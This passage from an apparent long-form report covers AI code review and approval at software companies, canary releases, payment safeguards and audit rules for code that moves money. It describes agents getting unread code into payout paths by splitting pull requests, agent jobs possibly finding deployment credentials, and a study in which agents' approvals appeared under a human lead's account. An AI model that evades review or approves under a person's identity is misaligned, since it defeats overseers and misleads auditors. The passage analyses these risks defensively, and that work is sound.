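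The percentages don't measure the same thing. Vercel's 58% is for one large repository, while Intercom's figure, from *AI is approving our pull requests*, is for its two main codebases. Ona's agent approves changes, but a person still merges them. Stark doesn't give the share that the agent approves, but it is probably large, since 73% of pull requests now get an approval within ten minutes, up from 13%.

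On the Claude Code team, which makes an AI approval product, a classifier decides whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals. The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Changes to billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that run the tests always need a person, according to paddo, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

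Stripe is the company in the table whose main business is moving money, and it reports that humans review the changes its agents write. The companies reporting success with automatic approval have therefore mostly tried it where a mistake does less harm, though this doesn't prove that automatic merging would fail at Stripe.

These companies also have reasons to publish good news, since Anthropic and Ona sell AI review and Vercel promotes its own agent. They also learn from one another. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes an AI that is the only reviewer for certain low-risk changes, and credits Intercom with publishing the method first. Several of the success stories may therefore reflect one approach tried on similar kinds of code.

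#### Whether reviewers gain time

At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes got their first review in 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have read more carefully, but Vercel also posts a warning on each high-risk change, which could prompt such comments. Reviewers rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes, almost the same share as before.

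One of those human approvals led to the only incident that Vercel traced to a rollback during the experiment. The classifier had rated a change to the site's redirects HIGH risk, and a person approved it. A better classifier can send risky changes to a reviewer sooner, but the reviewer still has to find the fault.

AI comments alone may not save time. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Overloaded people may have been more likely to try AI review, so the survey doesn't rule out a benefit. Respondents rated other strategies more useful, including giving reviewers more support and directing their attention to the most important concerns.

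### Why a low revert rate can mislead

A system that approves only easy changes should have few reverts, even if its reviews are worthless. In Vercel's figures, the repository's usual revert rate was 1.7%, but the rate for low-risk changes that people had reviewed was 0.39% (2 of 513). People reviewed both groups, so most of the difference probably comes from the changes themselves.

Vercel avoids the crudest error by comparing its 671 unreviewed low-risk changes with those 513 reviewed ones. But it didn't assign changes to the two groups at random. Review was optional for low-risk changes, and the 513 were the ones that somebody chose to review, perhaps because they looked harder. There were also only two reverts in total. If review made no difference at all, both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time by chance:

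(513 ÷ 1,184) × (512 ÷ 1,183) ≈ 0.19

The result could mean that review has no effect, or that it prevents a few serious faults that this sample was too small to include.

Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of those written by people. It treats this difference as evidence for its automated approvals, but people reviewed many of the AI-written changes. Agents are also involved in more than 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people write themselves may be unusually difficult or urgent.

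The same sorting makes the remaining human reviews look slower. At the messaging company Customer.io, AI-approved changes took a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours before the system existed. High-risk changes that went to people took about a day, according to *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. Reviewers there may not have become slower, since they no longer get the quick cases.

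Revert rates also leave out faults that nobody notices, such as a fee that is one cent too low.

### How to bound a failure rate when there have been no failures

Suppose each automatic merge has the same small chance *p* of a failure. The chance of seeing none in *n* merges is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce no failures only 5% of the time:

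e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Merges with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 (about the size of Intercom's pilot) | 3% |
| 671 (Vercel) | 0.45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 24,000 | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |

Vercel gives an upper limit of 0.6% for its own result, using a slightly more cautious method. Its repository gets about 400 pull requests a week, and 58% of those would be 232 merges. A failure rate of 0.45% would mean about one bad merge a week, which is still consistent with none in the first 671. The true rate may be much lower, but the experiment can't show that.

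The calculation also holds only if future changes resemble past ones. A thousand safe edits to help pages are no evidence that database changes will be safe. A new model or a new kind of task can also change the rate, so the count should restart after either.

### Splitting changes to avoid review

Size limits, such as Ona's 1,000 lines, give engineers a reason to submit smaller pull requests. Stark reports that engineers "naturally gravitate toward smaller, focused PRs" because large ones are more likely to need human review. Stark and Intercom both count this as a benefit, and Intercom's agent rejects large changes until somebody breaks them up.

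Smaller changes are usually easier to read and undo, but splitting work into them also raises the number of merged pull requests. Ona's merged pull requests rose from 1,316 to 4,149 in four weeks, and some of the increase may be the same work in more pieces. Its deployments per week, which rose from 329 to 1,037, are a quarter of those totals, so they aren't separate evidence.

Splitting a change across pull requests can also let code that no person has read affect payments. Suppose an agent's first pull request adds a rounding function that nothing uses yet. This could qualify for automatic approval under Ona's six criteria. A second pull request changes one line of the payout code to call the function. A payments engineer reviews that line, sees a sensible function name and approves it without reading the function itself.

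A size limit can't prevent this. When money code starts to use an existing file, a person should read the whole file, not just the line that refers to it. The company can also add up recent changes by the same agent or for the same task and apply its limits to the total.

### A rollout order

Anthropic's *Claude Ship* recommends starting in observe mode and enforcing the policy once its decisions match those of human reviewers. Vercel introduced its classifier in three stages, and Ona spent two weeks recording which human reviews added nothing beyond an approval. A payments company can use a stricter version of the same order:

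1. Observe. Run the system on every pull request, but let it approve nothing. Vercel needed about three weeks of changes to its instructions before the labels were accurate enough. It helps to hide the labels from reviewers, whose decisions will otherwise be influenced by them. The company can run the system on old pull requests too. When Intercom did this, its agent objected to a harmless-looking edit to one line of text, which turned out to contradict a validation rule elsewhere in the code.
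2. Compare its decisions with people's. Overall agreement is a poor measure, because a system that approved everything would agree with every careless approval. The useful cases are those where a reviewer found a real fault, or where a fault came to light after the merge. The Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test of its AI reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the score improves, as paddo reports.
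3. Enforce on one class. Help pages without prices or payment instructions are a good start. Adding several classes at once would make it harder to tell which one caused a problem.
4. Audit a random sample. Send some of the changes that qualify for automatic merging to a person anyway, mixed in with the ordinary queue. Reviewers who don't know which changes are part of the audit are less likely to skim them.
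5. Withdraw on a trigger set in advance. Someone should have the power to turn automatic approval off immediately, without waiting for a meeting about whether the fault was serious enough.

Auditing a larger share of changes gives a result sooner. If 100 changes a week qualify and people read 10% of them, reaching 300 audits takes 30 weeks. If they read half, it takes six. If those 300 audits find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is 3 ÷ 300 = 1%.

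Even this limit assumes that the auditors catch every fault. If they catch only 40%, as in the earlier estimate of a review's value, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (300 × 0.4) = 2.5%. The company can measure the catch rate by adding a few changes with known faults to the queue, as long as those changes cannot merge.

Vercel would have ended its experiment if the revert rate had gone above 5.1%, three times its usual level. At 400 pull requests a week, that limit allows about 20 reverts a week, which is far too many for a payments company. A better reason to stop is a single automatic merge that changes a payment or weakens the gate, even if it costs nothing. Such a change should never have qualified for automatic merging, so the company has to find out why it did before allowing any more.

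A new model should also send the system back to observe mode. Ona treats replacing the model as a material policy change, which needs approval from its head of product design and engineering. An owner of the company's Claude organisation can turn Claude Approvals off everywhere, and Anthropic says it then stays off even if someone merges a new policy file.

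## Deploying by hand

A person who deploys by hand may be the first to read a change that merged automatically. They also know things that reviewers of single pull requests didn't, such as what else has merged since the last release.

Deploying by hand only adds delay if the person deploying has learned nothing new since the merge, as when an engineer merges a one-line fix at 10:00 and clicks "deploy" at 10:05. A help site that can't affect payments can deploy automatically after every merge. Even for code that handles money, waiting to deploy lets changes pile up, and a larger release is harder to review.

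A person should decide whether to deploy, and a script should carry out the deployment so that nobody misses a server as Knight's technician did. Google's *Canarying Releases* states that "Deployments should be performed by computers, not humans."

### The procedure

1. Choose an exact version. Name the commit by its full identifier, because "the latest main" may change while somebody is still reading it.
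2. Read the combined diff between that commit and the version now running. Start with the changes that merged automatically, since nobody has read them, and then look for changes that affect each other. This is also the last chance to notice an old fee formula that a merge fault has brought back.
3. Confirm that the built files come from that commit. The build system should build them once and record a digest, a fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. The deployment script should accept only that digest. Google also recommends reproducible builds, which let a second machine build the same commit and check that the result matches.
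4. Get approval from an authorised person who wrote none of the changes and didn't ask an agent to write them. The approval should release credentials that no agent holds.
5. Release to a small share of traffic, such as 1% of sellers.
6. Compare payments and ledger totals with values calculated separately.
7. Widen the release or stop it, using limits set beforehand. Once it reaches everyone, have each server report the digest it is running.

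The second step takes time. A team that merges six 66-line changes a day has about 400 lines to read for each daily release, which takes two hours at 200 lines an hour. A weekly release would take ten hours. The approver can read faster if a colleague has already reviewed the code, but a team that releases weekly will be tempted to skip the reading.

In December 2025, an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, disrupted one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs. Amazon attributed the incident to misconfigured access controls, which it said could happen with any developer tool. Afterward, it made peer review mandatory for production access, the access covered by the fourth step.

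### Deployment environments on GitHub

GitHub calls a deployment target an environment, and each one can have its own secrets and rules. A payments team can create one for the canary and another for the full release, so that a person has to approve each stage:

```yaml
on:
  workflow_dispatch:
    inputs:
      digest:
        type: string
        required: true

jobs:
  canary:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
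    environment: payments-canary
    env:
      DIGEST: ${{ inputs.digest }}
    steps:
      - run: deploy-payouts "$DIGEST" --share 1

  everyone:
    needs: canary
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: payments-live
    env:
      DIGEST: ${{ inputs.digest }}
    steps:
      - run: deploy-payouts "$DIGEST" --share 100
```

Here `deploy-payouts` stands for the company's own script. It has to check that the digest belongs to a build from the main branch, because GitHub's rules limit which branch the workflow runs from but not which digest someone enters.

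The environments need required reviewers, and several of GitHub's settings are looser than they look:

- A team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers, but one approval is enough. Reviewers need only read access to the repository, so the list should name a group that contains only people.
- The option that prevents self-review applies to whoever started the deployment. An engineer can still approve their own code if a colleague pressed the button.
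- Administrators can bypass the rules by default. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes how they click "Start all waiting jobs" and leave a comment. The team should turn this off.
- The setting "Protected branches only" lets every branch deploy if the repository has no branch protection rules. It is safer to name `main` explicitly.
- On a company's own build machines, jobs don't run in an isolated container. An agent's test job shouldn't share a machine with the deployment job, or it might find credentials there.

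GitHub offers required reviewers for private repositories only on its Enterprise plan. A smaller company can keep the deployment credentials outside GitHub and give them only to the people who handle releases.

### How much a canary protects

The amount of money a faulty release can affect is roughly:

exposure = payments per hour × share on the new version × hours until someone stops it

Suppose a company pays out $2 million an hour and a fault affects every payment for half an hour. The exposure is $1 million, or $10,000 if a canary release limits the change to 1% of payments. The loss may be smaller than the exposure. For example, a wrong fee affects only part of each payment, but a fault that pays everybody twice loses the full amount.

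The canary's advantage depends on finding the fault just as quickly. A 1% canary that takes 50 hours to reveal a fault exposes the same $1 million, and rare faults can easily take that long. At an average payout of $400, the company makes 5,000 payouts an hour, and a 1% canary handles 50 of them. The faulty retry described earlier paid twice on about one payout in 2,000, so a half-hour canary would have about a 1% chance of including a duplicate. The canary would need to handle about 6,000 payouts to have a 95% chance, which would take five days. It would lose only about $1,200 in that time, but few companies would wait that long for a nine-line change. A test that simulates the timeout can find the same fault in seconds.

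The canary also has to check the payout amounts. Google's example compares error responses and speed between the old and new versions, and a wrong payout can leave both unchanged. Suppose a canary handles 2,000 payouts using Python's default rounding. If the amounts are evenly spread, about ten fees end in exactly half a cent, and five of those come out a cent too low. That is an error of 5 cents in about $12,000 of fees, and an alarm that allows a difference of 0.1% wouldn't go off until the error reached $12. The ledger has to match a separate calculation to the cent, and a person who knows the contract should own the script that does it.

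It's better to choose the canary group by seller than by request, because otherwise the new version might send a payout and time out, and the old version might then retry it with a different idempotency key. The group should also include some large sellers and every currency. One percent of payouts can contain far more or less than 1% of the money, so it's worth capping the total amount the canary can pay out.

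#### What companies have found

*Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that bad deployments had caused well over 75% of outages at CloudKitchens, which processes food orders. In the third quarter of 2025, the company's canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases. CloudKitchens runs a fresh copy of the old version beside the canary, so that a difference between them is more likely to come from the new code than from a busy hour or a cold start.

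At CloudKitchens, any failed check initially reversed the release, and false alarms annoyed the engineers. Now only proven checks reverse a release automatically, while less reliable ones alert the engineer or just record data. For payments, a ledger that doesn't balance or a second payment for one payout should stop the release immediately.

The 1,100 figure doesn't show how many faults got through. According to Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimated that canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is a useful share, but the rest would be left to other controls.

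### Changes that bypass deployment

Switching a feature flag can bypass both the pull request and the deployment approval. The company should therefore treat a change to any flag that affects fees or payouts as a deployment. A second person should approve the change, and it should apply to a small group of sellers first. The agent's account shouldn't have access to the flag service. When a flag is no longer needed, the team should delete it and the code it controls, so that nobody can reuse the flag as Knight did.

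Database changes can also make a canary ineffective, because the old and new versions usually share one database. If the new code runs for only 1% of sellers but changes the format of the balance table, the format changes for everyone. Dauginis and Chen have seen outages of this kind in which the canary had fewer errors than the old version, because only the canary could read the new format. An automatic comparison would have rated the version that caused the outage as healthier. CloudKitchens now also follows orders from start to finish across its services.

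A safer way to change a balance column is to spread the work over several releases:

1. Add the new column and leave the old one in place.
2. Write every balance to both, and copy the existing balances across.
3. Compare the two columns until they match for every account.
4. Start reading from the new column.
5. Delete the old column in a later release, after a restored backup has shown that the data can be recovered.

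Until the last step, the company can return to the old code without losing any balances. The comparison also gives the approver a clear condition for going ahead.

### When the money has already gone

Restoring the old code won't recover money already paid out, so the company also needs controls outside the payout code.

**Spending limits.** A separate program between the payout code and the bank can refuse payments above a set total. Suppose the company normally pays out $2 million an hour and sets the limit at $2.5 million an hour. If a fault then pays every seller twice, the program stops payments after about 37 minutes, when $1.25 million has gone out in duplicates. An equivalent limit of about $208,000 every five minutes would stop them after about three minutes and $104,000 in duplicates, but it would cause more false alarms when payouts arrive in bursts. Neither limit would stop the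 faulty retry, which adds only 0.05% to the total, so the company also needs a rule against making the same payout twice.

Payouts should have a stop switch that anyone on call can use without a deployment or a meeting. Restarting payouts should take two people. The program needs to check the switch before each payment. If it checks only when a job begins, a job with 50,000 payouts left will keep sending them after someone uses the switch. The team should practise using the switch and confirm that payments interrupted halfway don't go out twice on restart.

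**Held payouts.** If the company waits an hour before sending each payout to the bank and finds the fault within half an hour, the whole $1 million is still in its account. It can cancel the wrong payouts and recalculate them. Sellers who get paid daily will hardly notice an hour's wait, but a company that promises instant payment can't do this for everyone. It could hold only unusually large payouts and those to new bank accounts.

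**Correcting entries.** The company shouldn't edit or delete the wrong ledger entry, because it records what really happened. It should add a second entry that puts the balance right. If a fee rate of 0.15 instead of 0.015 took $30 from a seller on a $200 payout, the correction returns $27:

| Entry | Seller's balance | Company's fee income |
|---|---|---|
| Original fee | −$30 | +$30 |
| Correction | +$27 | −$27 |
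| Total | −$3 | +$3 |

A duplicate payout needs a different correction. The ledger should show the second $400 as leaving the bank and as money the seller owes. The company can ask for it back or, if the contract allows, deduct it from later payouts. When thousands of sellers are affected, somebody will write a script to make the corrections. That script also changes money records, and the people writing it will be in a hurry, so it should get a full review and run on a handful of accounts first.

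### Blockchain contracts

On a blockchain, smart contracts can enforce both the approvals and the waiting period. In a common arrangement, five people each hold a key, and one contract accepts a change only if at least three of them sign it. A second contract then holds the approved change for a fixed period, such as 48 hours, before anyone can put it into effect.

This arrangement stops a thief who steals one key from changing the contract. It gives less protection if one person keeps three of the keys, or if all the signers rely on the same website to show them what they are signing. Each signer should decode the change on their own machine and compare it with the reviewed code.

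The delay is expensive when the change is a repair, as it was at Compound. A fault that loses $20,000 an hour loses $960,000 over a 48-hour delay, and because the waiting repair is public, attackers can see where the flaw is. An emergency power to pause the contract limits the damage, but pausing can also cause losses. If a lending service stops liquidations, it protects borrowers from a false price, but if the market really falls during the pause, lenders are left with loans that the collateral no longer covers.

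### What research says about approvals

Many companies send important changes to a change advisory board, a group that meets to approve releases. The most cited evidence against this comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now at Google that studies how teams build and run software. (The European Union's financial resilience law has the same abbreviation.)

DORA's 2019 report *Accelerate* surveyed almost 1,000 people, most of them engineers or managers in technology. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers". DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. In its data, more approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases and more failures. The programme's 2018 book, also called *Accelerate*,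 described outside approval as "worse than having no change approval process at all", as Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* recounts.

The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Low performers were teams that released rarely, took months to get a change live, recovered slowly and had many failures, so a board could move a team closer to that group just by slowing its releases. The survey also took place at one point in time, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, which would produce the same pattern even if the approvals did no harm. The survey's failure rate counts only changes that visibly damaged a service and needed a repair.

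The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) analysed records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some boards rejected nothing all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Major changes are riskier to begin with, so their incident rate might have been higher without the boards. But a board that rejects nothing probably isn't catching many faults.

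Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, but sending every change to a board did not. This fits the other evidence. A board often knows less about a change than the team that made it, and a large number of trivial requests can distract its members.

None of this research tested the arrangement recommended here, in which a colleague who knows the payment code reads a small release and decides when it goes out. DORA's advice is closer to this arrangement than to automatic deployment without review. DORA accepts that no one person should control a change from start to finish, and recommends that another team member approve each change before it merges. Its current guidance also recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

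#### Findings from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have mostly examined how AI affects the speed and reliability of releases. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the programme's finding that AI raises output, "but often at the cost of stability". The finding came from a survey in June and July 2025, which according to TechTarget had about 5,000 respondents. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) argues that testing and change approval must grow with the volume of code. A board that meets every two weeks to approve changes can't easily keep up with that growth.

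Companies that sell measurement tools have published mixed 2026 figures. Faros, using data from 22,000 developers, reports a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request. DX found that many organisations' failure rates now vary by three percentage points either side of a 4% benchmark. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reported in October that the success rate for builds of the main branch had recovered from a five-year low. This doesn't contradict the other two figures, because it measures builds rather than failures in live systems.

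In March 2026, somebody at Amazon deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval, causing an outage that lost 6.3 million orders, according to NDTV, which relayed a Business Insider report on internal documents. The account doesn't show that a reviewer would have spotted the fault. Amazon then required two reviewers for changes to about 335 critical systems for 90 days. It denies that AI-written code caused any of the month's outages and says it introduced no new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Fortune reports that Amazon called its meeting about the outages routine, while an internal message described a run of severe incidents that needed immediate attention.

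### The case for small automatic deployments

Supporters of automatic deployment argue that releasing each change separately as soon as it merges is safer than releasing changes in batches. If 0.5% of changes contain a defect, a weekly release of 30 changes has a 14% chance of including at least one faulty change, and an engineer then has to find out which one it is. Releasing them separately doesn't reduce the number of defects, but each faulty release contains only one change to examine. Google adds that small releases are easier to reverse and get fixes to users sooner.

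The evidence supports small releases. DORA's best performers released several times a day and reported failures in 0 to 15% of changes, compared with 46 to 60% for low performers. The FCA found that financial firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer or less serious incidents. Neither finding proves that frequency was the cause, since well-run teams with modern systems find it easier to release often. The FCA also noted a slightly higher failure rate at firms that used more DevOps methods, though its sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

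The argument for small releases applies to code that handles money, but the argument for automatic releases does not, because it assumes that mistakes are easy to reverse, and mistaken payments are not. Automatic deployment also relies on alarms, which can detect a wrong amount only if someone has specified the right one.

A payments team should therefore release small batches at least once a day, with a person deciding on each release. Automatic deployment is also reasonable where separate code limits the possible loss to a small sum, as with the $10,000 promotion described earlier, and a canary checks every amount. Faster releases still need more support. Spotify reworked its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse releases after AI more than doubled its monthly merged changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

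### Emergency changes

If the payout code is paying sellers twice, the person on call should use the stop switch before anyone writes a fix. Once payouts have stopped, spending an extra half hour checking the fix does little harm.

The quickest repair may be to restore the previous version, but somebody first has to confirm that it works with the current flags and database. Knight's staff spread the fault by restoring old code. If the team writes a new fix instead, it should start from the version now running, because the main branch may contain unreleased changes that shouldn't be released during an emergency. GitHub's environment rules can allow the team to deploy the fix from protected branches such as `releases/*`.

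A second person on call should read the whole fix and approve both the merge and the deployment. The payment tests should run, and the canary can be short but shouldn't disappear. A full replay of past payments and a second code owner's approval can wait until the next working day. The team should then also:

- reconcile every payment made since the fault began;
- merge the fix into the main branch, so the next release doesn't bring the fault back;
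- remove any temporary access it granted;
- decide whether the change really needed the emergency route.

The last question matters because people will use the emergency route for ordinary work if it is much faster. The FCA found that emergency changes made up 3 to 5% of the total, but some firms labelled almost 20% of their changes that way. About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly below the rate for all changes. The FCA suggests that firms may have been more careful with emergency changes, or that they already had an incident open and didn't record another.

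DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough to handle emergencies. For a payments team, that means having two qualified people on call and a deployment script that takes minutes. If the normal process takes three days, engineers will bypass it, probably at night when nobody else is monitoring the balances.

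## What auditors require, and whether the merge record can show it

A company that moves money will probably have to prove to an auditor that it controls its code changes. The auditor typically picks a sample of changes from the past year and asks who approved each one and whether the tests passed first. Most companies answer from their pull requests. But a pull request identifies the approver only by account, and an agent may have been using that account.

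Five sets of rules matter most for code that moves or records money. None of them mentions AI reviewers, so the last column is a judgement based on their wording.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Is a second person compulsory? | Could an AI reviewer be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 (an accountant's report on a supplier's controls), criterion CC8.1 | Nobody by law, but many customers ask for the report | Not in the criterion, though auditors often expect one | Possibly, for low-risk changes |
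| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US law on company accounts), section 404 | Companies that file annual reports with the SEC | Not by name | Only as one control among several |
| PCI DSS (the card industry's security standard), 6.2.3 and 6.5 | Companies that store, process or transmit card data | Yes, if people do the code review | For the code review, but not for the approval |
| Rule 15c3-5 (US rule on access to exchanges) | Brokers and dealers with direct access | No | It can't replace limits on orders |
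| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU law on financial firms' technology) | Banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial firms in the EU | In effect, yes | Probably not |

### SOC 2

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's controls. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a "type 2" report covers both the design of the controls and whether they worked in practice.

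The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. One of them, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, document, test, approve and implement its changes, but doesn't specify who should approve them. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) adds "points of focus", including a process for approving changes before implementation and another for emergencies. The AICPA revised these points in 2022 without changing the criteria. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), a company doesn't have to meet every point.

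Audit firms differ in how much weight they give to review by a second person. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* interprets the 2022 revision to mean that nobody should approve or test their own work. An engineer who assigned a task to an agent and then approved the result would have trouble satisfying that firm. EY's summary of the same revision lists new points on patches and resilience but doesn't mention separation of duties.

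*Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, from Sensiba, another audit firm, calls for at least two people to be involved in every change. It lists several ways to do this, including enforced peer review and enforced approval of each release before deployment. A company that merges some changes automatically could therefore argue that the person who approves the release is the second person. The argument is much stronger if that person reads the automatically merged changes before releasing them.

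A SOC 2 report may not cover whether fees are correct. The AICPA's "processing integrity" criteria cover complete and accurate processing, but a supplier can leave them out and report on security alone. Business customers whose own accounts depend on the supplier's figures may ask for a SOC 1 report instead, because it covers controls relevant to their financial reporting.

### Financial reporting

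Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a company's management must assess every year whether its controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion. The Act has no rule on code review, but software calculates many of the figures in a company's accounts, so auditors check whether anyone could put an unauthorised or untested change into use. The usual frameworks call for separating incompatible duties, and a company too small to do that needs another control instead.

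Auditors also use change records to avoid repeating tests. US auditing standards let an auditor rely on an earlier year's test of an automated calculation if the calculation hasn't changed and the controls over changes are effective. If an agent could have altered a fee formula without a trustworthy approval, the auditor may have to test it again.

An AI reviewer could be one of these controls, but the company would need evidence that it works. An auditor can often test a deterministic check just once, but an AI reviewer's answers vary, so the auditor would probably need a larger sample. The chief executive and finance chief also certify the company's reports personally and can't delegate this to a model.

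This audit looks for errors large enough to mislead investors. At a large listed company, a rounding bug that costs $10,000 a month would be far too small to matter, so a clean opinion isn't evidence that every fee is right.

### Card data

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) applies its code-review rules to a company's own software on systems that hold card data or connect to ones that do. Payout code on a separate network might fall outside the standard.

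Under requirement 6.2.3, such software must be reviewed for security flaws before release, manually, automatically or both. For manual reviews, requirement 6.2.3.1 adds that the reviewer must know secure coding and must not have written the code, and that management must approve the change before release. "Management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

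Read literally, the standard requires three people for manual review and none for fully automated review. Section 6.5 narrows this gap by requiring documented approval of each change by authorised parties. It also separates development roles from live-system roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. According to the standard, two people would then have to collude to hide something. A company with few staff can use other safeguards, such as giving one person a separate account for each role.

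An AI reviewer could therefore do the review under 6.2.3. But the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which is guidance rather than a requirement, describes AI as unsuitable for "management-level authorization or approvals" because it can't accept responsibility. It also advises against fully automating the path from writing software to deploying it. AI may inform a person's decision and act on it afterwards.

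The guidance allows some approval in advance. For security patches, a person's authorisation may range from a blanket approval to a separate one for each system, depending on the risk. Automatic merging under written rules looks much like a blanket approval, but the guidance gives only patches as its example, so a company shouldn't assume that this extends to changes in fees.

The standard itself calls code review tiring, recommends reading small amounts at a time and advises companies to monitor reviewers' workload. A payments team that caps its review queue can cite this advice when managers complain about idle agents.

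### Brokers and European financial firms

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain controls that limit their financial exposure. The rule was a response to fast automated trading, according to the SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*. The rule doesn't require code review, but the SEC found that Knight Capital had broken it, partly because Knight lacked adequate procedures for deploying code. A broker that lets one person or agent release code unchecked therefore takes a legal risk as well as a financial one.

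An AI reviewer could help a broker meet this duty but can't replace limits that stop orders automatically. The broker must keep those limits under its own control, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. Some small firms have simpler rules. More detailed rules from the European Commission require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. So if Ana asks an agent for a change, she can't approve it, even though the agent wrote all of the code. Firms may assess and approve emergency changes after making them, if they have safeguards in place.

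The Commission's text refers to "functions" rather than people, so a firm might argue that a separate AI reviewer counts as a function. The argument is weak if the developers choose the model and write its instructions, because the reviewer then isn't independent of them. The firm's management also remains responsible for technology risk, whether a person or an AI approves the change.

### An auditor that accepted AI review

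At least one company has agreed with its auditors to stop requiring human review of low-risk changes. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, which circulated on Hacker News in May 2026, describes a software company whose output of code changes had risen 146% in a year, after adjusting for headcount. Engineers had previously approved every pull request, and the queue had become a bottleneck. Mirage worked out a new policy with its auditors at the accounting firm Richey May:

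- A script compares the changed files with a list of high-risk paths. One match makes the whole pull request high-risk, and the script checks again as the pull request changes.
- A person other than the author must approve a high-risk change.
- Claude Opus can approve a low-risk change. It posts a recommendation, and a separate step turns this into a formal GitHub review from a dedicated bot account. Anything short of a clear approval counts as a request for changes.
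- A label marks each change that the AI approved. Every week, a person reviews all of these changes, rather than a sample.

The list of high-risk paths is itself treated as high-risk, so an agent can't loosen it without a person's approval. Mirage's records also show which approvals came from a model, because the bot has its own account.

The policy has two weaknesses for money code. First, any file that isn't on the list counts as low-risk, and the condensed list that Mirage published covers logins, database changes, dependencies and build files, but not billing. Second, the weekly review happens after the merge. That delay is acceptable for a dashboard label, but the faulty retry described earlier cost $40,000 a day, so a similar change that went live just after one review could lose $280,000 before the next.

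The agreement shows that one audit firm considered the design reasonable. A type 2 opinion would also require evidence that the controls worked, and another auditor could disagree. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, posted on the user forum of the compliance-software company Vanta, a practitioner asks whether anyone has tried dropping human approvers for some changes and how they define "approval" in their controls. SOC 2 reports also vary in quality. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns about firms that sign large numbers of them, often within days or weeks. The warning isn't about Richey May, but it is a reason to ask what an auditor tested before relying on its agreement.

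### Approvals at Bashi AI

Mirage's records show that a model approved a change. At Bashi AI, an agent submitted approvals that the records attributed to the technical lead. Adam Manji's study of Bashi AI is unusually useful because he was that lead and could compare GitHub's records with saved logs of the agents' sessions.

Bashi AI builds software that reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. The software doesn't move money, though a wrong figure could influence a loan. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected their documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Manji led the engineering team, which included two software engineers. The team's AI agents had no GitHub accounts of their own. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through Manji's account, and the engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts.

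The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Of these, 229 had an explicit sign of an agent's work. Another 428 had no such sign but came from the lead's account, and judging by the logs, agents probably opened nearly all of them. The two groups total 657 pull requests, or 84% of those merged.

The company's rule required approval from another account and a pass on a required check before a change could enter the main branch or a release could enter production. Manji tested each merge against a strict version of this rule, in which the approval and the passing check both had to come before the merge and apply to the exact version that merged. The results exclude 63 pull requests from a bot that updates dependencies.

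| Period in 2026 | Merges | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main branch only | 263 | 263 |

Of the 391 changes during setup, 379 had passed the tests, but 264 had no approval from another account before the merge, and 22 had an approval for an earlier version. Administrators could still merge without approval at that stage.

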